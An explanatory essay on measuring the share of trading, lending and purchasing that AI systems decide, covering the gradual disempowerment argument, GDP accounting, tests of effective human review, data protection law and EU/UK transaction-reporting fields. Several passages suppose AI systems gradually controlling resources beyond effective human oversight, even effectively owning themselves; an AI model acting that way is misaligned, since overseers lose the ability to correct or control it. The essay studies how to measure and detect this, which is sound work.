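# Measuring AI control over resource allocation, and whether GDP would register human exclusion

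## Why growth might hide a loss of human control

Resource allocation means deciding where money, labour, energy, land and equipment go. A bank does this when it chooses which businesses to lend to, and a family does it when it spends its wages. AI systems now make some of these decisions, and official statistics do not record how many.

That gap raises two measurement problems. The first is finding out what share of trading, lending, purchasing and investment AI systems decide. The second is that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, could in principle keep rising while people decide little of what the economy does and receive little of what it produces. Governments and investors use GDP as their main gauge of an economy, but it is far from obvious that GDP, the other figures in the national accounts or market prices would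 register this state of human exclusion.

### Workers and customers

Economies have mostly served people because firms need people to do the work and to buy what they produce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports US figures for both. The labour share, the part of national income that pays for work, has stayed near 60%. The household consumption share, which is household spending on goods and services divided by GDP, has stayed near 70%.

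Their example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably get one because farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas, mostly acting for their own gain, built a supply chain and keep it running. They serve coffee drinkers because the drinkers have money, and most drinkers have money because somebody pays them to work.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the 60% labour share as stable for over a century, relying on the Penn World Table, an academic database of national accounts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different series, which covers businesses outside farming and divides what they pay for labour by their output. That series fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since it began in 1947, according to the news site Popular Information. Fortune (2026) had already reported a record low of 53.8% for the third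 quarter of 2025, when GDP and corporate earnings were both rising. The Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6% lower than a year earlier. The link between economic growth and people's pay may therefore have been weakening for a quarter of a century. Because the decline started long before firms had anything like today's AI, a falling labour share is weak evidence of AI displacement on its own.

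Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could loosen both ties without a takeover or any AI system seeking power. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to the work that was left. A calculator did the sums, but a person still had to judge which sums were worth doing. If AI can make those judgments too, people may have no other kind of work to move to.

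The next step in the argument is that ordinary business incentives favour replacing people with AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and AI has few equivalent costs. Firms and students who expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive still. As wages shrink relative to the economy, so does household spending power, unless governments redistribute on a scale they never have before. An economy that needs less human labour therefore also depends less on human customers.

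Managers hand over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI systems because the systems may choose faster or better, and a company that insists on close human oversight risks losing to one that does not. This process is separate from any fall in wages, and could happen while wages are still high or long after they fall.

People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, through boycotts, strikes and ethical shopping. Kulveit and colleagues think people's unplanned influence matters more, through what they happen to buy and the judgement they bring to their jobs. They also concede that, when they wrote, individual people's decisions still guided most economic activity, with a small part delegated to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics. They cite no measurement for this. Their paper is entirely argument, and the version at the International Conference on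 Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is labelled a position paper in its title.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their consumption but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. They might live well on dividends, state payments or a basic income while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues expect this outcome to come with strong growth and visible prosperity, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". In the extreme case, almost all economic activity would go into AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities, without anyone's standard of living necessarily falling.

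In absolute disempowerment, people consume less and become less able to meet their basic needs, even if the economy grows. AI-run businesses might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop making resource-intensive goods for people because other customers pay more, and the infrastructure behind those goods would decay. Some things, especially entertainment, could stay cheap, so the damage would be uneven and at first easy to mistake for ordinary inflation in a few markets.

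Whether a small share of a huge GDP would make people rich depends largely on prices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if GDP became astronomically large, even a minute share of it would be enough. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) replies that this fails if growth happens mostly in a virtual sphere while food and other essentials stay scarce. Competition for these essentials would push up their prices, and a minute share of income would buy little of them. The paper cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, where demand for crops as fuel competed with demand for them as food.

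The same growth in GDP in money terms can leave households richer or poorer, depending on what happens to the prices of the things they buy. Suppose, for illustration, that GDP in money terms grows a hundredfold while households' share of national income falls from 60% to 3%. Households then have five times as much money as before. If the prices of the things they buy haven't changed, they are five times richer and disempowered only in the relative sense. If those prices have risen tenfold, households can buy only half as much as before, and the disempowerment is absolute.

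### Earlier versions of the idea

Bostrom's book also contains the best-known image of growth without beneficiaries, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). Bostrom imagines a future in which huge numbers of digital agents compete so hard that anything unproductive disappears, possibly including consciousness. The result would be "a society of economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", which he calls a Disneyland with no children. His worry is about whether any being in the economy has experiences that matter. An economy could exclude people even if its digital agents were conscious, so human exclusion is a milder condition and easier to look for in statistics.

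Alexander applied the idea to the economy in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). The essay starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive a child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for sound commercial reasons. An algorithm-run fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials. Once every company has changed in this way, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run firms that supply other algorithm-run firms. Alexander writes that this economy "would have all the signs of economic growth we have today".

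In the smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so both can keep expanding even if no one else wants steel or robots.

Alexander set out the scenario but doubted it. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on, so a closed loop of companies should form only by accident. Every chain of ownership should also end with a human investor. Alexander worried more about drift along a very long chain of companies. If each of a hundred layers of firms serves the next one slightly wrongly, the hundredth may be doing something no person would want.

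An economist's blog post, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), argues that if people own the iron mines, robots cannot multiply without their consent. This is a good objection to a runaway loop. It has less force against relative disempowerment, because an owner can collect dividends for decades from a company while an AI system chooses all its purchases and investments. Ownership at the start also doesn't guarantee influence later. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

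### What goes into GDP

Alexander's claim about "all the signs of economic growth" is partly about accounting, so testing it requires knowing how statisticians calculate GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), which compiles the national accounts, describes three ways to do this, by production, by income and by spending. *Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2007), the bureau's primer, illustrates all three with a loaf of bread. A farmer grows wheat without buying any materials and sells it to a miller for $1. The miller sells the flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells the bread to a consumer for $7.

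| Stage | Cost of inputs | Sales | Income earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer (wheat) | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Miller (flour) | $1 | $3 | $2 |
| Baker (bread) | $3 | $7 | $4 |
| Total | $4 | $11 | $7 |

The production method takes total sales of $11 and subtracts the $4 that the miller and the baker spent on inputs, leaving $7. The income method adds the $1, $2 and $4 that the producers earned, which also gives $7. The spending method counts only the $7 that the final buyer paid.

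The $4 is intermediate consumption, meaning goods and services that producers use up in making others within the period. Statisticians subtract it because the price of the loaf already includes the cost of the flour, which includes the cost of the wheat. Adding all the sales together would count the wheat three times and the flour twice. The total would also depend on how many firms share the work. If the miller and the baker merged and made the same amount of bread, total sales would drop from $11 to $8, while GDP would stay at $7.

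The baker's oven, by contrast, counts in GDP as a final purchase. It is capital formation, which is spending on assets that producers use for more than a year, such as machines, data centres and software. For Alexander's two companies, this means that GDP leaves out steel that a factory uses up but includes a durable mining robot.

For a whole country, the spending method adds household consumption, business investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports because retail and investment data do not separate domestic goods from foreign ones. Since consumption includes imports, the 70% consumption share does not mean that 70% of American production goes to American households. If households buy more imported televisions, consumption and imports rise by the same amount, so the consumption share rises while domestic production and GDP stay the same.

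McCulla and Smith's loaf example can also show how GDP might miss human exclusion. All $7 of income pays for labour and a consumer buys the whole output, so the labour share and the household consumption share are both 100%. In one invented variation, a company replaces the baker with a machine and keeps the $4 as profit. GDP is still $7, but the labour share falls to three-sevenths, about 43%. In a second, the same prices apply to a chain of ore, steel and a machine tool that another company buys for its factory. GDP is again $7, but household consumption is zero.

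The people who compile GDP would not consider this a defect, and McCulla and Smith state that GDP is not a measure of well-being. The accounts also contain the two shares that moved in the example, one on the income side and one on the spending side, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes them at different times. It can use only the spending method for its first estimate, about 30 days after a quarter ends. The income figures typically come with the second release, so the news usually reports growth before anyone can see how the income was divided between labour and capital.

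### Who decides and who receives

Human exclusion combines two conditions, receiving little of what the economy produces and having little control over it, and either can occur without the other. A retired couple living on an index fund receive part of the economy's output but decide almost nothing about it. Conversely, a few owners might closely direct a large automated economy while most households get very little from it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on this danger of power concentrating among a few people, and they want equal attention given to the possibility that power passes to AI systems.

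The national accounts track who receives income, though imperfectly. For example, their income measures leave out gains in asset prices, so a family living off rising share prices appears poorer than it is. The accounts don't record who makes spending decisions. The baker's $3 payment for flour looks the same whether the baker or a purchasing program chose the miller.

Kulveit and colleagues propose three economic measures that would begin to fill the gap:

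- AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from both labour and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make
- the scale of unsupervised AI spending

They also suggest measuring how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that depend on people. But they do not estimate any of these measures or specify which corporate decisions are major, how much supervision would exclude a purchase, or where the data would come from. AI's share of GDP is also ambiguous. It could mean the income that AI systems generate, most of which might go to human shareholders, or the resources that AI systems themselves control.

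The second and third measures are both versions of what can be called the AI decision share, meaning the share of a given set of allocation decisions, by number or by value, that AI systems make without effective human review. The two versions can give very different results. For example, if software places 990 stationery orders at $10 each and a manager places 10 machine orders at $100,000 each, the AI decision share is 99% by number but about 1% by value. Both figures also depend on what counts as effective review, since a manager who approves every order without reading it isn't really making the decisions.

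## What counts as a decision made by AI

Anyone calculating an AI decision share first has to decide how much a system must do for a decision to count as its own, which kinds of system qualify, whether to look at single transactions or the policies behind them, and whether to add up decisions, money or assets. Two careful statisticians could choose differently and get very different shares from the same company's records.

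### Advising, deciding and acting

An AI system can advise a person who then decides, make a decision that a person may reverse, or decide and act alone. Engineers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) has a scale for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf. Its five levels take their names from the role that remains for the user:

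- An operator directs everything the agent does.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission.
- An observer can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

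At the ends of the scale, a buyer who operates a purchasing agent makes the decisions, and one who only observes it does not. The approver level is harder to classify. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to $500 without asking. The agent clearly decides purchases within that limit, but who decides the larger ones depends on what the approver does with each request. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as something designers still have to learn to prevent.

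The AI decision share covers transactions by systems that act alone and those where people follow a system's advice without effective review, whatever the company calls the system. Counting only the systems that act alone gives a dependable minimum, because nobody reviewed those transactions. Adding every system that gives advice gives a maximum, because the total then includes purchases that a manager thought through and might well have made anyway.

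Companies' descriptions of their systems are a poor guide to whether AI makes the decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* indicated that in practice the tools were making them. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. A survey asking companies whether AI "supports" or "makes" their decisions would therefore probably understate the AI decision share, at least in hiring.

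### Rules, learned models and agents

Automated decisions can come from fixed rules that people wrote, a model that learned patterns in past data, or an agent built on a language model. The agent can also choose what information to look for and what to do next.

The case for not counting fixed rules as AI decisions is that a person has already made the choice. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept. Its payment system then accepts or rejects each card, but the business made the decision. In the ICO's contrasting example, a lettings platform makes the decision because it evaluates the person, analysing their rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before allowing or blocking a lease.

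One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the person who set the rule could have predicted the outcome in each case. They could for payment cards, but not for a model that weighs hundreds of variables. A points-based scorecard that a bank employee wrote by hand is a borderline case, because the employee chose every weight but nobody considered each applicant's particular combination of facts.

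There is also reason to count fixed rules, since an applicant rejected by a scorecard has no more contact with a human decision-maker than one rejected by a learned model. If statisticians ignored the scorecard, a bank that replaced it with a model would show a sudden jump in its AI decision share, although no employee had lost any decisions. But counting every standing order and automatic stock refill would make the share high from the start and could hide later shifts of decisions from people to AI.

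Counting only agents would capture the systems most likely to take over managers' work, such as choosing suppliers, but it would leave out credit scoring. Publishing a separate figure for each kind of system avoids having to pick a single definition and lets readers see whether AI is replacing people or older software.

### Transactions, policies and goals

Suppose a company's software makes every purchase of paper, ordering more whenever fewer than ten boxes are left. A manager set that policy, and the directors gave the manager the goal of keeping costs down. The AI decision share for paper is 100% if statisticians count purchases and zero if they count policies or goals.

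Transactions are the easiest to measure because companies already record them, and EU trade reports identify the person or algorithm behind an investment decision. But a purchase triggered automatically by a threshold involves very little choice. The policy that sets the threshold matters more because it determines thousands of orders, and control would really shift when software began choosing the threshold too. Policies are harder to list than purchases, though, and it is less obvious how much money to attribute to each.

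Setting goals is closest to what people usually mean by being in charge, but goals are so broad that people could keep setting them while AI chose everything else. For example, a board that tells an AI system to raise profits and leaves the rest to it still sets the goal. A measure of AI control based on who sets the goals could therefore stay at zero throughout the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

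Official bodies already differ in whether they focus on individual decisions or on the policy behind them. The ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because design happens long before the system assesses anyone. National accountants care more about policy. The UN Statistics Division's *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)* is a draft chapter for the System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP. It gives the example of a corporation that certifies aircraft as safe. A government may control the corporation's policy by setting the safety criteria, without controlling its judgement of any individual aircraft.

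A bank's directors could control its lending policy while a model decided each loan. Statisticians could report how much money is under each kind of control, but should not add the two amounts, because that would count the same money twice.

### Decisions, money and assets

The remaining choice is whether to measure AI's share by the number of decisions or by the money they allocate. Suppose that in one year a lender's software approves 900 loans of $2,000 each with no human involvement, and its staff approve 100 loans of $100,000 each. AI's share is 90% by number and about 15% by value ($1.8 million of $11.8 million).

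Counting by number shows how often people meet an automated decision, which matters to the 900 small borrowers. But it depends on how a company divides up its business. If software splits one large order into a hundred small ones, AI's share by number rises even though the company buys the same things. Counting by value avoids this problem and shows more about where resources go.

Some decisions also tie up resources for much longer than others. Suppose the small loans last one year and the large ones ten, borrowers repay everything at the end, and the lender repeats the same lending every year. After ten years it has $1.8 million outstanding in small loans and $100 million in large ones, so AI's share of the loans outstanding is only about 2%. This measure suits lending and investment, where past decisions keep money committed, but it responds slowly when companies start handing decisions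 to AI.

Figures for loans made also leave out refusals. Suppose the software turned down another 300 applications, each for $100,000, before any employee saw them, and there were no other refusals. The software would then have decided $31.8 million of the $41.8 million that customers applied for, or about 76%. The staff still approved every large loan, but they saw only 100 of the 400 applications for one.

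### Testing whether human review is effective

The 15% figure is right only if the lender's staff really decide the large loans. Suppose a model advises on all 100 of them and staff accept its advice on 98. If those 98 loans count as AI decisions, the software and the model together decided $11.6 million of the $11.8 million, or about 98%.

| Measure | All large loans count as human decisions | The 98 count as AI decisions |
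|---|---|---|
| Number of loans made | 90% | 99.8% |
| Value of loans made | about 15% | about 98% |
| Value of loans outstanding after ten years | about 2% | about 98% |

The lender's records cannot show which column is right, because an override rate of 2% is compatible with very different kinds of review. Suppose that at one lender the model gives bad advice on two loans in every hundred, and staff who read every file catch both. At another, the model gives bad advice on twenty in every hundred, and staff override two that a colleague happened to mention and accept the rest unread. Both lenders have the same override rate, but only the first has effective human review.

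Changes in the rate are ambiguous too. A fall might mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Staff may also agree with a model because it learned from their past decisions and imitates them. A high rate is also weak evidence of supervision, since a company that wanted to look well supervised could tell its staff to reverse a few decisions each week.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wanted companies to identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone did not make a review inadequate. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. A statistician could track the pay and workload of staff who often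 override it to check whether they are penalised.

The time staff spend on each case can rule out effective review but cannot prove it. Nobody can assess a long loan application in ten seconds, but someone who leaves a file open for twenty minutes may not be reading it. Averages can also mislead. The ICO describes a manager whose software marks job applicants green, amber or red. The manager looks first at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. If the manager spent ten minutes on each of 10 green candidates and ten seconds on each of 90 red ones (invented figures), the average would be 69 seconds, far from the time spent on a candidate in either group. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, so statisticians should examine review times for approvals and refusals separately.

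A more direct test is to plant errors. An auditor adds fabricated applications to the reviewers' usual work, with the model's advice to approve the loan attached. Each application has a fault that a competent lender should notice, such as a stated income that does not match the payslip. If staff at the first invented lender catch 18 of 20 planted errors and staff at the second catch one, the auditor can easily see the difference that the override rate concealed. However, reviewers who suspect a test may work more carefully than usual, and auditors can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

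Statisticians can also find out what reviewers would do without the system by hiding its advice on a random sample of cases. Suppose staff agree with the model on 80% of the cases where they can't see its advice and on 98% of those where they can. The advice changes about 18 decisions in every hundred. Those changes may well be improvements, since the test measures how far the model determines the outcome, not whether the outcome is good. If staff cannot reach a decision without the system, perhaps because they lack the underlying data, they cannot review its advice either.

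None of these tests gives a single correct AI decision share. For the invented lender, an honest report would give the range from 15% to 98% by value and use the test results to argue for a figure within it. The tests also need repeating, because a review process that works for 100 loans a year may fail at 10,000. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may come to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee.

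The ICO gives no override rates, review times or planted-error results for the employers it examined. Its evidence is a good reason to doubt how companies describe their own review, but it is not enough to calculate how much of that review is ineffective.

### Legal tests

Data protection law distinguishes between human and automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example the regulation gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, provided there are safeguards.

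The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse" after reading a computer's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

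The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the legal website Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and the harder question was whether a score is a decision. The Court held that a score is a decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

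The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, because its work was merely preparatory. The bank would have to explain the decision, but generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

The ruling supports classifying a decision by what determined it rather than by who formally signed it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that always follows it and advice at a bank that often does not, so statisticians need evidence of how each bank uses it. They must also avoid counting the score and the refusal as two decisions about one loan. The German court's finding concerned refusals, so it is weaker support for treating the invented lender's 98 approvals as AI decisions. A bank might automatically reject every applicant with a low score but still examine those with high scores closely.

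The UK has replaced Article 22 with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act also lets companies make many more automated decisions than Article 22 did, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention.

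In its draft guidance, the ICO expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant information into account

Meaningful human involvement has to happen in every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software raises customers' credit limits automatically. An employee looks at a case only if the customer complains, so the decision to raise the limit has no meaningful human involvement.

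The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". This test would classify all 100 of the invented lender's large loans as human decisions, even if staff never opened a file, and give an AI share of 15% by value. The test of meaningful involvement could give any figure up to 100%, depending on what staff did.

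Statisticians can borrow these tests but cannot rely on the legal definition to count AI decisions. Data protection law covers significant decisions about people, so it does not apply when software buys steel for a factory or lends to a large company. The definition may also change, because ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICO's guidance was still a draft and the ICO had not yet written the code it is legally required to produce on the subject. If official figures followed the legal definition, a new regulation could make the AI decision share jump even if companies had changed nothing.

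### Deciding, owning and controlling

An AI system can decide how to use resources it does not own, and can do so inside a company it does not legally control. Trusts already separate these roles. As the UN Statistics Division explains, a trustee may legally own a family's assets and be responsible for investing them, while the beneficiaries bear the risks and receive the rewards. An AI system that managed the investments would make the trustee's decisions without the trustee's legal title or the family's income.

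The draft national accounts chapter defines control of a company as the ability to determine "general corporate policy", meaning the main financial and operating policies behind its strategy. Control does not have to include running the company from day to day. For private companies, statisticians normally look for an owner with more than half of the votes. Control can also pass down a chain of companies. If A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C, then A controls C, although A's share of C's profits is only 36%.

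An agreement can separate control from ownership even further. The US regulations on foreign investment, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), give the example of a partnership in which two investors own 49% each and a third partner, who owns 2%, has sole authority over all important matters.

Lawyers disagree about how far to look beyond votes when deciding who controls a company. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, have followed two approaches, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) calls functional and formal. Under the functional approach, judges consider every source of influence over what a company does, so a shareholder with relatively few votes may still count as controlling it. Under the formal approach, they look at power over the board and, in practice, require at least a third of the votes.

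A company's directors might always adopt the strategy that an AI system proposes and not know how to evaluate another one. If control is measured by votes, the shareholders still have complete control and the AI system has none. A functional approach, which is closer to the idea of effective human review, would at least raise the question of whether the system controls the company. National accountants already partly take this approach when they judge whether a government controls a company. They consider who appoints the board and senior staff, and whether a dominant customer or lender can dictate policy, but they have no equivalent list for AI.

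Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. The national accounts could not easily show this, because an entity counts as a separate economic unit only if it can own assets, make economic decisions and be held legally responsible for them. A company run entirely by an AI system could meet those conditions even if the AI system itself could not, but it would appear in the accounts as an ordinary company.

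## Measuring AI's share of trading and fund management

Financial trading has better records of who makes decisions than most of the economy. Since January 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to report each trade in shares, bonds and many derivatives to regulators and identify the person or algorithm responsible. The UK kept this system when it left the EU. These reports are the closest existing data to a measure of AI's share of decisions, although "algorithm" covers far more than AI. Investment funds have no comparable reporting requirement, so estimates of how much money AI manages rely mostly on what fund companies choose to disclose.

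### Naming the algorithm behind a trade

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016). Firms enter in field 57 the person or algorithm that made the investment decision (to buy or sell a particular instrument). They enter in field 59 the person or algorithm responsible for executing it, for example by choosing the exchange or broker. The Commission wanted this information because whoever makes these choices may be responsible for market abuse. Several of the gaps in the data exist because the rules weren't designed to measure automation.

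Under Article 8, a firm completes field 57 only when it trades for itself or for a client who has given it a discretionary mandate, permission to choose investments without asking each time. If a customer tells a broker to buy 100 shares, the broker names nobody in field 57 because the customer made the decision.

Firms identify people in the reports by a country code and a national identifier, and algorithms by a code that the firm makes up. Each set of program code or trading strategy needs its own code, whatever markets it trades in, and the firm must use that code consistently and never assign it to another algorithm. A regulator can therefore follow one algorithm across markets and years, but can't tell from the code what kind of algorithm it is. And because every firm makes up its own codes, firms running the same software could report it under different ones.

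Many trades involve both a person and an algorithm. For execution, Article 9 requires the firm to decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Article 8 has a similar rule for investment decisions that several people make together, but none for a trader who acts on a model's suggestion. Two firms with identical trading desks could report the same decision differently, one under the trader's name and the other under the model's code.

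Borrowed algorithms cause further trouble. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, explained how to report them in an answer to a question about the rules. ESMA (2020) considered firm A, which buys an instrument for itself using an execution algorithm that belongs to firm B. Firm A must enter its own trader or algorithm, whichever was primarily responsible for using B's algorithm, and never the code for B's algorithm. If B's algorithm reaches the exchange through A's membership, the two firms file three reports on one purchase:

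| Report | Entry in field 59 |
|---|---|
| Firm A, as B's client | A's own trader or algorithm |
| Firm B | The code for B's execution algorithm |
| Firm A, as a member of the exchange | "NORE", meaning nobody in the firm was responsible |

Adding up the reports would count the purchase three times, perhaps attributing it once to a person, once to an algorithm and once to no one. If B is not an investment firm and has no duty to report, A's entry stays the same and the algorithm that placed the orders may not appear in any report.

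### Whether regulators will keep the fields

Both the EU and the UK are cutting back transaction reporting to save firms money. In July 2026, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommended replacing three overlapping reporting systems with one. It also listed optional fields that national regulators should stop prioritising in the near term, such as option type and the short-selling indicator. Fields 57 and 59 are not on the list, but ESMA has yet to decide what the single template will contain, so they could still be dropped. The parent law's article on *Transaction Reporting* (2016) gives them some protection because it requires firms to identify the people and algorithms responsible, but ESMA is asking legislators to amend that law.

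The UK's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is cutting the report from 65 fields to 52, according to its *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime*. The final rules, in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), keep both fields, renumber them 51 and 52, and take effect on 3 April 2028. Until then, firms follow the UK copy of Article 8, which the FCA reproduces in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

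Some of the new wording would affect the measured share of decisions made by AI. Where more than one "person or algorithm" makes an investment decision, the firm must determine "the person" with primary responsibility. Read literally, this requires firms to name a human for every decision involving both people and algorithms, which would lower the measured AI share. This may be loose drafting, since the FCA's execution rule also uses "the person" but then requires firms to set criteria for determining "the person or algorithm" responsible. The FCA also expects the named person to have had some practical involvement in the decisions, which should discourage firms from naming the head of trading every time.

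The new UK rules also let one firm rely on another to report a trade between them. The firm that doesn't report must pass on details of its client, but not the identity of its algorithm. The EU's rules for passing orders between firms require both, so some algorithms that would appear in EU data will disappear from British data. The FCA is also dropping currency derivatives and 7 million instruments that trade only on EU venues. A British series would therefore jump in April 2028 even if nobody had changed how they trade.

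The FCA's table also appears to contain a numbering mistake. A note makes fields 41 to 52 inapplicable whenever the instrument is on the FCA's reference list, because the FCA can look up the details itself. That reasoning works for fields 41 to 50, which describe the instrument, but not for fields 51 and 52, which describe who made the trade. If firms followed the note as written, the data on algorithms would disappear for most ordinary shares. The FCA planned to consult on the technical specification in October 2026, which gave it a chance to correct the note.

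### Calculating a yearly share

A regulator could turn a year of reports into an AI decision share as follows:

1. Remove cancelled reports and keep the corrected versions.
2. Link the reports that different firms filed about the same order, and keep only the one from the firm that made the investment decision.
3. Set aside trades where the client decided, because field 57 is blank for these.
4. Add up the value of the remaining purchases and sales, and find how much has an algorithm's code in field 57.
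5. Ask firms whether each of their biggest algorithms uses fixed rules, a learned model or an AI agent.
6. Test a sample of the decisions reported under people's names for effective human review.

The regulator should treat the purchase and the sale in each trade as separate decisions, since a person may make one and an algorithm the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that purchases and sales total €1,000 billion, excluding duplicates. Clients decided €400 billion and investment firms €600 billion. Field 57 contains an algorithm's code for €420 billion of the firms' share. Firms tell the regulator that fixed rules decided €250 billion of this, learned models €150 billion and agents €20 billion. The other €180 billion is recorded under people's names, but the sample suggests that for €30 billion of it they accepted a learned model's advice without effective review.

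| What the regulator counts | Value | Share of the firms' €600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm executed the trade (field 59) | €540 billion | 90% |
| An algorithm made the investment decision (field 57) | €420 billion | 70% |
| A learned model or agent made the investment decision | €170 billion | 28% |
| As above, plus decisions that people approved without effective review | €200 billion | 33% |

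The last row is the AI decision share for investment firms. The regulator can get the 90% and the 70% from the reports alone, but it needs the firms' answers to get to 28% and the tests of human review to get to 33%. These two steps are expensive, although the regulator could start with the few algorithms that trade the most.

The estimate for the whole market is much less precise. The clients' €400 billion might include trades by a retired teacher who chooses shares from a newspaper and by a foreign hedge fund whose software sends thousands of orders through a broker, and field 57 is blank for both. AI's share of the €1,000 billion could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if AI made none of the clients' decisions, to 60%, if it made all of them.

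Exchanges could narrow that range. The new UK rules require them to keep records of the orders they receive, including orders that never lead to a trade. They must also identify any algorithm behind an investment decision, even when the member that sent the order has no reporting duties. But if a hedge fund trades through a broker that is a member of the exchange, and is not a member itself, the fund's algorithm can still go unrecorded.

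The EU rules exclude some activity from the reports, including securities lending, collateral transfers and share purchases through dividend reinvestment plans. Most of these require little decision-making, but securities lending is an allocation decision that software can make.

Outside researchers can't do the calculation because firms send transaction reports to regulators in confidence, and the reports contain clients' names, birth dates and identity numbers. A regulator could still publish yearly totals without identifying anyone.

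### What published shares of algorithmic trading count

Regulators and exchanges discuss algorithmic trading more often than AI trading, and the legal definition is broad. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, EU law covers trading in which an algorithm, with limited or no human intervention, automatically determines whether to place an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. Software that only routes orders to an exchange doesn't count.

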